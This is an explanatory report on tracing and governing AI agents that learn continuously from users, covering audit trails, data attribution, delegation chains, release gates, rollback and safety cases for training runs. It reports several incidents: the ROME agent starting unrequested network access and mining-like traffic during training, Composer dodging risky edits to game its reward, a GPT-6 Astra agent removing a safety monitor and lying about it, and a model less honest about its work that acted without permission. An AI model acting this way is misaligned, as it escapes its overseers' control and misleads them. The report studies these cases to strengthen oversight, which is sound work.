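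| Earlier trace | Session | The checkpoint or checkpoints that produced it |
| Approval or waiver | Number of the event | The person, the reason, and what the decision covers |

The graph grows quickly because each checkpoint learns from sessions that the previous checkpoint served. If every batch contains 100,000 sessions and a new checkpoint is trained every five hours, checkpoint 500 has 4.8 million sessions in its ancestry from the last 48 steps, or ten days. The ancestry of the model that deleted the invoices therefore includes almost every recent customer. Lineage can show which data the model was exposed to and rule out data it never saw, but it cannot identify the sessions that taught the model to delete folders.

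Following the links forward gives more decisive answers. If the company discovers a bug in its reward code, the graph lists every checkpoint the bug affected. In an unbroken loop, that includes every checkpoint after the bug first affected training, since each starts from the weights of the one before. Correcting the code does not remove what the model has already learned from it. To be sure of a model unaffected by the bug, the company would have to return to the last checkpoint before it and train again without the affected sessions.

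The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose supplies many of these links. Training and deployment software reports technical events, such as the start of a training run, an evaluation, a saved checkpoint, a completed deployment or a change to which users receive the model. People add three kinds of decision. An approval authorises an action, such as using a dataset or widening a release. A risk waiver permits a departure from a normal control within a stated time or scope. An attestation states that something is true, such as that an evaluation is complete or that a licence covers the data. For each decision, people record its owner, the reason, the models or data it covers, and references to the supporting documents.

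Waivers can matter in an investigation, but they are easy to lose. Suppose a safety test kept failing for technical reasons, and a manager waived it for 24 hours. At Composer's pace, that waiver could cover five releases. If the checkpoint that deleted the invoices went out 30 hours after the waiver began, the waiver had expired and nobody had permission to skip the test. An investigator can establish this in minutes if the waiver and the release are in the same log, but may never do so if the waiver is in somebody's email.

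Shared identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment let an investigator find all the events for one deployment and put them in order. When a supplier will not share its logs, Ojewale and colleagues suggest that it publish a signed pointer to each relevant event, with a few details that are safe to disclose, such as the model version and a hash. The customer's auditor can then check that the two companies' records refer to the same model.

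Ojewale and colleagues also published a small open-source Python library. It attaches to Hugging Face's training software, registers datasets, records hashes of the requests and responses at a server, and lets managers enter approvals, waivers and attestations from a command line. All the events go into one hash-chained file. The library shows that a single log can hold technical events and human decisions without much change to existing code. It is weaker evidence of how such a log performs in practice, because Ojewale and colleagues claim modest overhead but report no timings, they invented the bank and hospital cases, and the sample log comes from the library's own demonstration components. Users also have to add encryption and control who may read the log themselves.

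The format has standard fields for the model and the dataset but none for the parent checkpoint or the reward code, so the operator of a loop would have to put these in the free-form details or an added profile. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that even a complete trail proves the order of events but not that one caused another.

### Finding the version behind a ten-day-old action

By the time the customer complains about the invoices, the company may have released 48 newer checkpoints under the same product name. If the customer knows only the day the folder was deleted, any of five or six checkpoints could have deleted it. Examining the current version would reveal little about the one that did.

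The best starting point is the session identifier, which the customer may still have in the application's history. It leads to the trace, which gives the checkpoint's hash for the call that deleted the folder. If the customer has lost the identifier, the account name and the folder's path should be enough to find the session. When only the time is available, investigators must look up which checkpoint was live at that moment, and even a small error in the time can lead them to the wrong one. In winter, 3 p.m. in New York is 8 p.m. in UTC, which servers commonly use. An investigator who forgets this five-hour difference will pick the preceding checkpoint.

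Even the exact time of an action is not enough to identify the version if the company runs A/B tests, which give different users different versions at once. If a new checkpoint is gradually replacing an old one while the company compares two sets of instructions, four combinations are live at the same time. A deployment record may show that half the users had each set of instructions, but not which set a particular customer had. Companies often calculate the assignment from the account number, and investigators can repeat the calculation if they have the rule and settings from that day. Recording the assignment with every call is safer.

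Tracing a behaviour back into training raises a similar problem. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report by an Alibaba-linked team, describes a system that trains the model while rollouts are still running. Its "asynchronous ratio" limits how many versions old a rollout may be, counting from the version it began under. With a ratio of 2, the batch that turns version 100 into version 101 can contain rollouts that began under versions 98, 99 and 100, and the trainer discards anything older. As with Intern-S2-Preview, a rollout that began under version 98 may also have finished under a later one.

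The starting version is useful in training for measuring how stale a rollout is, but it can misidentify the version that produced a particular action. If the agent sent a harmful command near the end of that rollout, version 98 may have played no part in it. Investigators need the version for each model call, which is easy to record in NorthCUA because it changes weights between calls.

### The ROME case

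*Let It Flow* also describes a real case in which investigators traced actions back to ROME, an open-source agent, while it was in training. The first sign of trouble came from outside the training system, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the development team's training servers. The violations included attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

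The team first treated this as an ordinary security incident, probably caused by a misconfigured network rule or an outside intruder. But the violations returned intermittently over several runs, with no clear pattern in time. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its system telemetry and RL training traces, and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent called tools and ran code. In the model's logs for those episodes, the team found that the agent had started the calls that led to the traffic. Neither the task prompts nor the tasks themselves required these calls.

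The team needed both sources, because the firewall log did not identify the program behind the traffic and the training traces recorded the commands without raising an alarm. The match in time is the weaker part of the evidence, because an agent in RL training calls tools almost constantly. The team's platform can run tens of thousands of simulated environments at once. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an RL campaign by the company Reflection with over 100 million rollouts in four weeks, or about 41 a second. At that rate, a firewall alert timed to the nearest minute would coincide with the start of about 2,500 rollouts. The contents of the tool calls are much better evidence, and an identifier for each sandbox in both logs would make the match nearly certain. The ROME team's account does not give the number of alerts, the share that the team matched, or the model versions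 involved.

The matching therefore explains the execution of the actions well but their cause only partly. The team concluded that the actions were side effects of RL optimisation. That may be right, but logs from RL runs cannot separate what the model learned from RL from what it would have done anyway. Running the same tasks on the pre-RL checkpoint would have tested this directly. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* added some confusion by reporting that the behaviour had not appeared in the training stage, whereas the paper traces it to RL episodes on training servers.

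The paper does not identify who was responsible. It describes network rules for every sandbox on the platform, but does not explain whether those rules were in force at the time or who maintained them. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reported in March 2026 that the team and Alibaba had not immediately responded to questions.

### Which data taught the behaviour

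The easiest way to test a cause is to change the input while keeping the training data the same. In the invoice case, the company can load the stored checkpoint and run the same task 200 times with a suspicious file and 200 times without it. If the model deletes the folder in 60 runs with the file and two without it, the file was a large part of the cause. If the rate hardly changes, investigators can vary the other inputs and then examine the training. The model's written reasoning may suggest where to look, but it does not always show what caused the model's choice.

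Training-data attribution tries to measure how much particular examples contributed to a behaviour. Its standard is a comparison between two models, one of which trained without the examples in question. If f(D) is how often a model trained on data D shows the behaviour, the influence of a set of examples z is:

I(z) = f(D) − f(D without z)

Retraining a large model for every suspicious session would take far too much compute, so many methods estimate influence from gradients. Here, a gradient is the direction to move the weights to make a given output more likely. An example scores high if training on it moved the weights in the direction that favours the behaviour. Suppose a model has only two weights and the behaviour's direction is (1, 0). Training on session A moved the weights by (0.2, 0.1), and training on session B moved them by (3, 4). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding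 the results gives A a score of 0.2 and B a score of 3. B scores higher because it moved the weights further, although A moved them in a direction closer to the behaviour's. Dividing each score by the size of the movement reverses the order, giving 0.89 for A and 0.6 for B.

Some attribution methods work well on models trained on fixed collections of text. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) compares a model adjusted to make an output more likely with one adjusted to make it less likely, and measures how the change affects the fit to the training examples. Its results agreed strongly with those from models retrained from scratch. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) retrieves the training passages most similar in meaning to the output instead of estimating causal influence, because the classical calculation is intractable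 at its model's scale. This can help an investigator find a source, but a passage can resemble an output without having caused it.

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested attribution in RL on a small model with 1.5 billion weights. Nautiyal first used ten warm-up examples to teach the model to associate the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", so that RL could reinforce the habit. During the first 200 of 1,000 RL steps, Nautiyal gave a large bonus to some of the rollouts that contained QZXBT. A good attribution method should find the rollouts that received the bonus.

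The methods found the steps where learning took place, but not the rollouts responsible. About 40% of the rollouts they ranked highest had received the bonus, compared with 9% expected by chance. But ranking by the size of the gradient alone, without any information about the behaviour, did about as well, at between 38.5% and 42.2% in three repetitions. The training method uses only differences in reward between rollouts of the same task. The bonus created such differences, so it also made the updates larger. When Nautiyal looked only at early steps in which the model had learned something, every method, including a random ranking, stayed within about three percentage points of chance.

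The test's design partly caused that failure, because it gave all rollouts in one step the same gradient. Scoring each rollout separately produced unstable results. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing, one method scored 0.624 on one set of rollouts from a trained model and 0.526 on another set from the same model. The method did better when it used only the trigger word's tokens, so that approach may be promising.

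Retraining without some of the data gave a clear result. In an earlier, closely matched set-up, removing the bonus rollouts reduced the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three repetitions, while removing the same number of other rollouts changed nothing. In the first repetition, the model still showed the behaviour in about 65% of tests after the removal, because the warm-up had already taught it. These results come from one independent researcher, who tested one small model and one artificial habit with a concentrated cause. Real habits may be harder to trace. Nautiyal cites work by Blank and colleagues, who found that the examples behind a model's tendency to flatter were spread so widely that filtering them out would remove much of the data.

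Nautiyal's training logs contained hashes of the rollouts instead of their text, so the separate scoring had to use newly generated rollouts. An operator who erases session contents and keeps only hashes will have the same problem.

In a live loop, even the retraining test is incomplete. *RL-IF* (2026) divides the influence of RL data into two effects. Removing a rollout changes the next weight update (the optimisation effect), and the changed model then produces different rollouts for later training (the sampling effect). An operator can regenerate those later rollouts in simulation, but not in a loop like Cursor's, where they depend on customers who will not repeat ten days of work with a different model. The operator can retrain on the recorded sessions without the suspicious ones, but this leaves out the sampling effect.

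Tracing a behaviour to a reward can be easier than tracing it to individual rollouts. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes the company's investigation of ChatGPT's increasingly frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins. According to the text as reposted by traeai, an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. OpenAI then compared outputs from RL training that contained the creature words with outputs from the same tasks that did not. The reward for the Nerdy style consistently gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words.

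The comparison kept the task the same, so it is good evidence that the reward favoured these words, but it does not measure how much of the habit came from the reward. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but even though it does not release a model every five hours, it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. Goblin mentions rose again in that model, which never launched with the Nerdy personality.

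Attribution scores can also influence later models. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) describes a method that scores each RL episode and uses the scores to filter out potentially spurious reasoning. An operator using this method would need to record the filter's version and the episodes it rejected, because the filter affects what the next model learns.

Different attribution methods can give different answers, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that somebody acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports the claim they want to make. A company investigating its own loop should therefore choose its method and its controls before it sees any results. At present, measuring the influence of training data by actually retraining the model gives much stronger evidence than any gradient-based score, but retraining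 isn't feasible for most complaints.

### Delegation and the identity of agents

The agent that the customer was talking to may have passed the job "clear out old files" to a sub-agent, which then called the delete tool. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls the resulting difficulty the transitive delegation problem. Each handover may shorten the instructions or lose part of them, and the last agent may use a credential that identifies the software but not the user. The file service can then verify which program is calling, but not whether the customer agreed to delete any invoices.

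Researchers distinguish several relationships that a single name in a log would not separate. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) separates identity binding, which establishes on whose behalf an agent acts, from delegation, which limits the authority passed to it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) adds ownership, which connects an agent to the human responsible for it. In that scheme, delegation is temporary and the owner can revoke it early. These relationships may involve different people. In the invoice case, the customer authorised the task, but somebody at the company may be responsible for the agent.

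*HDP* (2026) proposes a token that would preserve the chain. The token records who gave the authorisation, the permitted scope and the session, and each agent in the chain adds a signed entry. The file service, or later an auditor, could verify the whole chain with the issuer's public key and the session identifier. In the example, the chain might show that the customer allowed the removal of temporary files and that the main agent passed on a broader instruction. The token cannot prevent this by itself, so the file service also has to refuse requests outside the scope. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes delegations with conditions, resource limits and a maximum number of further handovers, as well as full delegation, in which the agent acts for the person without constraints. An auditor can identify a breach much more easily if the delegation had limits.

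*AI Identity* (2026) claims that no production system can establish who authorised an action taken after several delegations, and describes the main technical remedies as pre-production. Existing products solve simpler parts of the problem. For instance, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests, so a website can check that a request came from that agent. The signature does not show which person authorised the request or what that person had allowed.

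In a loop, an agent's weights keep changing, which also raises the question of whether it is still the same agent. A credential issued to the product would cover 48 different models in ten days. A new credential for each checkpoint would identify the exact model, but other companies would have to keep up with every release. It seems more practical to issue the credential to the deployment and record the checkpoint's hash in the trace. The operator would then need a rule for how large a change must be before the credential is checked again.

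Several companies may each hold only some of the records needed to trace an action. After Singapore convened researchers, AI companies and government institutes in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped draw up guidance on this. They define auditability as the principle that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both while it runs and afterwards. They divide the work of identification and record keeping as follows.

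| Role | Duties for identity | Duties for records |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Document where the model comes from, and signal material changes such as fine-tuning | No separate logging duty |
| Agent developer | Build the system that issues credentials and carries proof of who authorised what | Build logs of inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, and let users inspect what the agent did for them |
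| Deployer | Set identity rules, and renew checks when the agent or its model changes | Adapt logging to the setting, protect the logs, and monitor them |
| Operator of the orchestration layer, which coordinates several agents | No separate identity duty | Keep the records coherent between agents and organisations |

The contributors call their findings exploratory, and the table fits a loop imperfectly. Cursor develops the model and the harness and serves the result to users, so one company has most of the duties and few outsiders to check its work. A customer that connects Composer to its own systems becomes a deployer, but it cannot renew its checks after a model change unless Cursor reports the change. The duty to signal material changes is therefore the most demanding for a loop. The guidance lists fine-tuning as an example of such a change, so on a literal reading Cursor would have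 to send a signal every five hours.

### When the person named had no real control

Complete records can still lead to an unfair result. The log may name an engineer who approved the checkpoint that deleted the invoices, but that engineer may have seen only a page of test scores and had no authority to stop the release. The delegation chain names the customer first, though the customer could not have known a sub-agent existed. A log that always identifies a person could make it easy for a company to blame whoever was most closely connected to the action.

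*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) accepts much of this objection. It warns of an accountability vacuum in long chains and concedes that a user may be unable to audit a distant sub-agent, or that expecting them to may be unreasonable. It proposes a "liability firebreak", a point fixed by contract at which an agent must either take on full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for renewed authority. An agent has no money and cannot appear in court, so a company would have to accept the liability on its behalf. The liability would then fall on a party that chose the sub-agents and could have limited their permissions. The option to stop and ask is weaker, because a user who receives 20 such requests a day will probably stop reading them.

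The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose can record how much control a person had. It includes who could change or roll back a deployment, and the evidence and conditions attached to each decision. An investigator can therefore compare an engineer's formal role with their actual powers. Ojewale and colleagues also warn that such logs should not become an excuse to surveil workers, and that access to the logs should itself leave a record.

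The objection is a good reason not to assume that the named person is at fault, but leaving the name out would mainly protect the people who designed the process. Suppose the log shows that one engineer approved all 48 checkpoints in ten days, usually within 40 seconds of opening the test results, and had no power to delay a release. Those entries would be poor evidence against the engineer but strong evidence against the manager who set up the job that way.

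## Who approves a change to the model

The engineer who spent 40 seconds on each checkpoint came in after other people had chosen the training sessions, written the reward, and decided which tests a new model must pass. If an operator requires approval only for the finished weights, whoever makes these earlier decisions can make them without approval.

### What counts as a change

At least six kinds of change can alter how an agent in a loop behaves. The table shows one workable way to divide authority over these changes in a company like the one in the invoice case. The system prompt is the standing instructions that the harness places before every request. Each approval should also include the approver's name, the time and the reason.

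| Change | Who proposes it | Who approves it | Who reverses it, and how | What the approval must name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The training system, automatically | The release owner, one by one or through rules set in advance | The engineer on call, by restoring a stored checkpoint | Hashes of the checkpoint and its parent, the test results, and the users who will receive it |
| Training data | Data engineers | The data owner and a privacy officer | The data owner, by excluding the data from later batches | The source, the version of the filter, and the permitted use |
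| Reward code | Researchers who train the model | A researcher from another team and the safety lead | Either approver, by restoring the old code | Both versions, the behaviour that should change, and the first checkpoint affected |
| System prompt | Product engineers | The product owner and a tester | The engineer on call, by restoring the old text | The exact text, and the checkpoints tested with it |
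| Test suite | Anyone who finds a gap | An evaluation team that trains no models | The evaluation team, by running the old suite again | Tests added and removed, and a reference version's scores on both suites |
| Start or continuation of a training run | The research lead | Senior research and safety managers, each with a veto | Any of them, by stopping the run; staff on call can pause it | The compute budget, tools, network access, stopping conditions and expiry date |

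Often a change can be only partly reversed. Restoring an old system prompt takes seconds, but in a loop the next checkpoint may already have been trained on sessions that ran under the new prompt. Reverting a change to data or reward code also leaves its effects in the weights.

Cursor's experience is a good reason to state the expected effect of a change to reward code. Part of Composer's reward comes from the edits it makes. Jackson and colleagues found that the model had learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. The editing rate would have dropped steeply if Cursor had not noticed this in its monitoring and modified the reward. But asking a question is often right, so a reviewer who saw only the new code could not judge whether the correction went too far. If the approval gave an expected range for the editing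 rate, somebody could compare the actual rate with it a week later.

Anyone who controls the test suite can control the releases, because removing a test lets through a checkpoint that failed it. But tests do have to change. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in ways the existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and later restored limited access. A company that changes its suite should run the old and new tests on the same reference version, or it won't be able to compare this month's models with last month's.

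The approval rules can also change. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, lists who may propose updates to it, including the Safety Advisory Group, the head of preparedness and the general counsel. Material updates go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish company, and OpenAI commits to publishing the changes and its reasons within 30 days. An operator could handle changes to its release rules the same way.

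### Approving each checkpoint, or a range in advance

If a person must approve every checkpoint, someone has the chance to reject each version before it reaches users. A release every five hours requires 33 or 34 decisions a week, many of them at night. If each review takes an hour and the loop waits for it, the cycle lengthens to six hours and releases fall to 28 a week. This modest slowdown is acceptable if the reviewer can learn something useful in that hour.

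Human judgement stopped a release in September 2026, when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship model. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says the new model was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. She adds that it pushed ahead without asking permission and sometimes reached for outside tools when that might be unsafe. Researchers had raised these concerns during internal testing. The differences between the new model and the flagship were large enough for them to find, but two checkpoints five hours apart will usually differ much less.

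The alternative is to approve a range of changes in advance, together with the tests each change must pass and the conditions that stop the process. US medical device law allows a version of this. A manufacturer normally needs the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review a significant change to a device, but Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the agency approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission.

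The FDA's guidance on these plans for AI-enabled software recommends three parts. A description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer plans to make. A modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with acceptance criteria set in advance. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. The device must keep its intended use, and the manufacturer should not go ahead with a change that fails its criteria. The guidance covers both changes that software makes automatically and changes that people make.

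Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act uses a similar idea for high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring or education. Such a system needs a conformity assessment, which checks it against the legal requirements, and a new one after any "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn after release, a change to the system and its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires a detailed description of these changes and of the technical measures that will keep the system compliant.

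A general coding agent is not a medical device, and the Act does not class it as high-risk merely for writing code, so neither text would normally apply to Composer. Both still help in judging whether advance approval could work for a loop. For example, the manufacturer of software that marks suspected fractures on X-rays can plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and require the new version to find a set share of the fractures in a sealed collection that radiologists have labelled. The change is specific, the right answers are known, and the test images resemble those the software will process in use.

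The operator of a coding agent can describe its training procedure just as precisely, but users' reactions determine what the model learns from it. Nobody at Cursor planned for Composer to avoid risky edits by asking questions. A plan consisting only of "the model will learn from its users" would not meet the FDA's recommendation that changes be specific and verifiable. It should also fail Article 43(4), because it would predetermine neither the change nor the resulting performance. The wording leaves some room for a provider to argue that a minimum score on defined tasks predetermines performance. But if the predetermined range were wide enough to include anything users might teach the model, almost no learned change would count as substantial.

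Advance approval therefore fits the parts of a loop that the operator can hold fixed or measure. A plan for the coding agent could allow new weights trained with the existing reward code and data sources, while freezing the tools, network access and system prompt. Every checkpoint would have to pass tests against both its predecessor and a fixed reference version. The loop would stop automatically if the editing rate left its approved range, or if the agent bypassed an approval step in a test. The plan would expire after seven days, and a named person would compare the current model with the reference version before renewing the plan. By then, there would be enough change for that person to examine.

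Company rules written for named releases can work badly in a loop. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI decides at least every six months whether to update the safety report for its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. An operator that ships an improved checkpoint every five hours could always claim this exemption. Another exemption, for models whose capabilities haven't materially changed since the last update, works better because small changes add up until the exemption no longer applies.

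### What a release gate can detect

A gate that compares each checkpoint only with its predecessor can miss a large decline. Suppose it allows a loss of up to 0.2 points on a test scored from 0 to 100. Over 34 releases in a week, a model could fall by 34 × 0.2 = 6.8 points, from 60 to 53.2, without once failing the gate. A second rule would limit the total decline, for example by rejecting any checkpoint that scores more than two points below the version that people approved on Monday.

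Both rules assume that the test can measure such small differences. A score from a limited number of tasks is only an estimate of how the model would do on all tasks of that kind. For a pass rate p on n independent tasks, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation, is:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a 60% pass rate on 500 tasks is √(0.6 × 0.4/500), or about 2.2 points. The gate compares two such scores, and if they come from separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference is √(2.2² + 2.2²), or 3.1 points. To block no more than 5% of checkpoints that are just as good as their predecessors, the gate must allow an apparent loss of up to 5.1 points. It would then block a checkpoint that is truly one point worse only about 9% of the time. If all 34 checkpoints in a week were just as good as their predecessors, it would still block an average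 of 1.7 of them.

Detecting a one-point loss 80% of the time would take about 30,000 tasks for each version. Running both versions on the same tasks requires fewer, because a hard task is then hard for both. If the two versions get different results on one task in ten, the standard error with 500 tasks falls to 1.4 points, and about 6,200 tasks are enough. A large operator has the computing power to run that many, but finding thousands of different, realistic tasks is harder. Repeating the same 500 tasks a dozen times reduces the effect of randomness in the model's answers but doesn't make the tasks more representative.

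Losses are easier to detect against a fixed reference because they accumulate. At the end of the bad week, even the comparison on separate sets of 500 tasks would have about a 71% chance of detecting the 6.8-point gap. An operator can also save a large, expensive test for the weekly renewal and use the small one to catch sudden failures in between.

Live traffic is another way to measure small effects. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues measured a 2.28% rise in edits that users kept and a 3.13% fall in dissatisfied follow-up messages. A popular product supplies far more sessions than a test suite can, but customers use the new model before its effects are known, and their reactions reflect only the faults they notice.

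Average scores are the wrong measure for rare, serious faults. If a checkpoint deletes a folder without permission in one session in a thousand, a test of 500 sessions has only a 39% chance of detecting it. Such behaviour needs tests designed to provoke it, with their own pass marks. Otherwise, a checkpoint that is more dishonest but better at programming could get a higher average score than the one before it.

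### Signed models and rollback

A gate is useful only if the servers run the model that passed it. To ensure this, a release service can hash every file in the approved checkpoint, list the hashes in a manifest and sign the manifest with a private key. Before loading the model, each server recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has swapped or altered a file, the server does not load the model.

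When an operator sends its servers only the difference between two versions, as Cursor did in Composer 2's simulated training, each server has to hash the rebuilt weights, even if the difference is signed. The same signed difference applied to the wrong parent produces a model that nobody has tested. Reading a terabyte at two gigabytes a second takes a little over eight minutes on one machine, or about half a minute if 16 machines share the work.

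A signature proves that the holder of the key released the file. It shows that a second person approved the change only if there is separation of duties, the rule that no one person can both make a change and approve it. The account that trains the model should be able to save checkpoints but not sign them, and the account that signs them should have no access to training. OpenAI's framework lists multi-party approval among its protections for unreleased weights, along with encryption and detailed logs. Those controls limit access to the weights, and a release also needs more than one person.

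At 34 releases a week, a program will probably hold the signing key and use it whenever a checkpoint meets the approved plan. People then have to guard the program's settings as carefully as the key. An engineer who can lower the minimum score from 58 to 50 can release a failing model without using the key themselves. The signed manifest should therefore include the version of the plan and the test suite, so that an investigator can see which rules the program applied.

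Rollback means putting an earlier checkpoint back into service. This can take minutes if the operator keeps recent checkpoints ready, and the engineer on call should be able to do it without approval. The engineer may also have to restore the earlier harness and system prompt, because the old weights may be untested with the new ones. The earlier checkpoint may also contain a fault that a later one fixed.

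But rollback changes only what happens next. Suppose checkpoint 300 starts deleting customers' folders, and the company notices ten releases later and restores checkpoint 299. The folders are still gone, and any emails the agent sent are still in people's inboxes. The faulty models' sessions are also still in the training store, and if the trainer uses them again, it may teach checkpoint 299 the same behavior. The company has to quarantine those sessions and look for other models that learned from them. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's training guidelines, includes a recommendation that training systems should make it easy to find every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading other models, so that engineers can remove its influence.

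Sometimes an operator must also make sure nobody serves a checkpoint again. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved and barred researchers from using it, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach*. This is better than deleting the weights, which investigators may still need.

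### When models write and review the changes

Separation of duties developed for organisations in which people did the work, but models now write much of the software that trains their successors. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written over 80% of the code accepted into the company's shared codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In September 2026, Anthropic added that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" here means that Claude led the work under human supervision, a level of autonomy that Anthropic calls AL4.

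Both figures come from Anthropic, which used its own models to make the ratings behind the second. Neither figure measures who approved the work. A company where a model writes 80% of the code could have a person read every change or almost none.

Having people review every change soon becomes impractical. If models propose 10,000 changes a month and a careful review takes ten minutes, reviewing them all takes about 1,670 hours, the full working time of ten people. Another model can review the changes, but it may share the blind spots of the model that proposed them. Suppose the changes contain 100 faults and one reviewer finds 90 of them. A second reviewer that is just as good but makes unrelated mistakes would miss about one of the remaining ten, while another copy of the first reviewer might miss all ten.

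The author's description of the change may also be false. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) mentions an incident that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, in which a GPT-6 Astra agent removed a safety monitor from code and lied about it. A reviewer who relied on the agent's summary could have approved that change. The reviewer, whether a person or a model, should therefore examine the changed code and the test results before reading the explanation.

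Separation of duties can still work if the operator applies it to powers instead of job titles. An agent that writes a change should have its own credentials and should not be able to approve anything or act through an engineer's account. A model from a different developer would be a better reviewer than another copy of the model that wrote the change, though two models trained on similar data may still make similar mistakes. Changes to reward code, tests, monitors and release rules should always need a person's approval. If these make up 2% of the 10,000 changes, reviewing them takes about 33 hours a month, which one person can manage. The record should distinguish review by a model from approval by a person, because only the person can later answer for the decision.

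### Permission to train

Approval at release comes too late for a model that acts on real systems during training, so somebody also has to decide whether a run may start and whether it may continue. OpenAI faced this decision in August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own policy had committed it to pausing development at the "critical" level, and that the company had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

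Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned RL run remained on hold while smaller runs tested the model's behaviour and the safeguards. Since the July attack, the company had also been deciding case by case whether research could resume code execution, and a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting for more secure systems.

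The post named the kinds of evidence OpenAI wanted before the large run could go ahead, but not what results would be good enough or who would decide. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, as it later wrote in *Path to Astra*. An outsider could not have told from the August post alone whether the run had met its conditions or OpenAI had relaxed them. An approval that named the tests and pass marks beforehand would have avoided this ambiguity.

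On 28 September, while training of its most capable models was paused again, OpenAI proposed a more formal procedure in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, under which developers would need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI concedes that making safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

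According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on a Chinese financial news site, the safety case has to cover how training shapes the model's behaviour, how its environment contains it, and how monitors watch it. Another member of staff then looks for flaws in the case and independently estimates the risk in a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. The case next goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case and any incident response, and this counts in their performance review.

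Approval under these guidelines is not permanent. If somebody finds a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security hole, the company should activate a plan to pause all affected runs. A run should also pause automatically when nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. These conditions matter more in a loop than in ordinary training because a loop has no natural end when somebody would review it.

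The veto is the best feature of the proposal. Under a majority vote, two research managers could overrule the head of safety, but here one refusal is enough to block approval. thezvi objects that all the named veto holders belong to one level of management, and would like to add the board and members of the technical staff. The objection seems right, since the managers are likely to share deadlines and a view of the competition. The guidelines do require the company to open its safety cases to internal oversight bodies and give auditors enough access to check them, but that access doesn't let them stop a run.

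The guidelines recommend using agents to find and repair faulty training environments. Such a repair can change what earns a reward, so it should need the same human approval as a change to reward code. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only RL training, not deployment. When a model learns from customers, the same session is both training and deployment, so the operator needs a single approval that covers what the agent may do to the customer's files and what the trainer may learn from the result.

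By November, OpenAI had put part of this into practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. The company also now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so it is unclear how often it does. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements that same month with four outside assessors, whose work should complement the safety cases.

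### The cost of waiting

OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers. In its November post, OpenAI acknowledged that the new requirements slow its releases. It did not publish how much money or how many days it lost, so outsiders cannot weigh these losses against the benefit.

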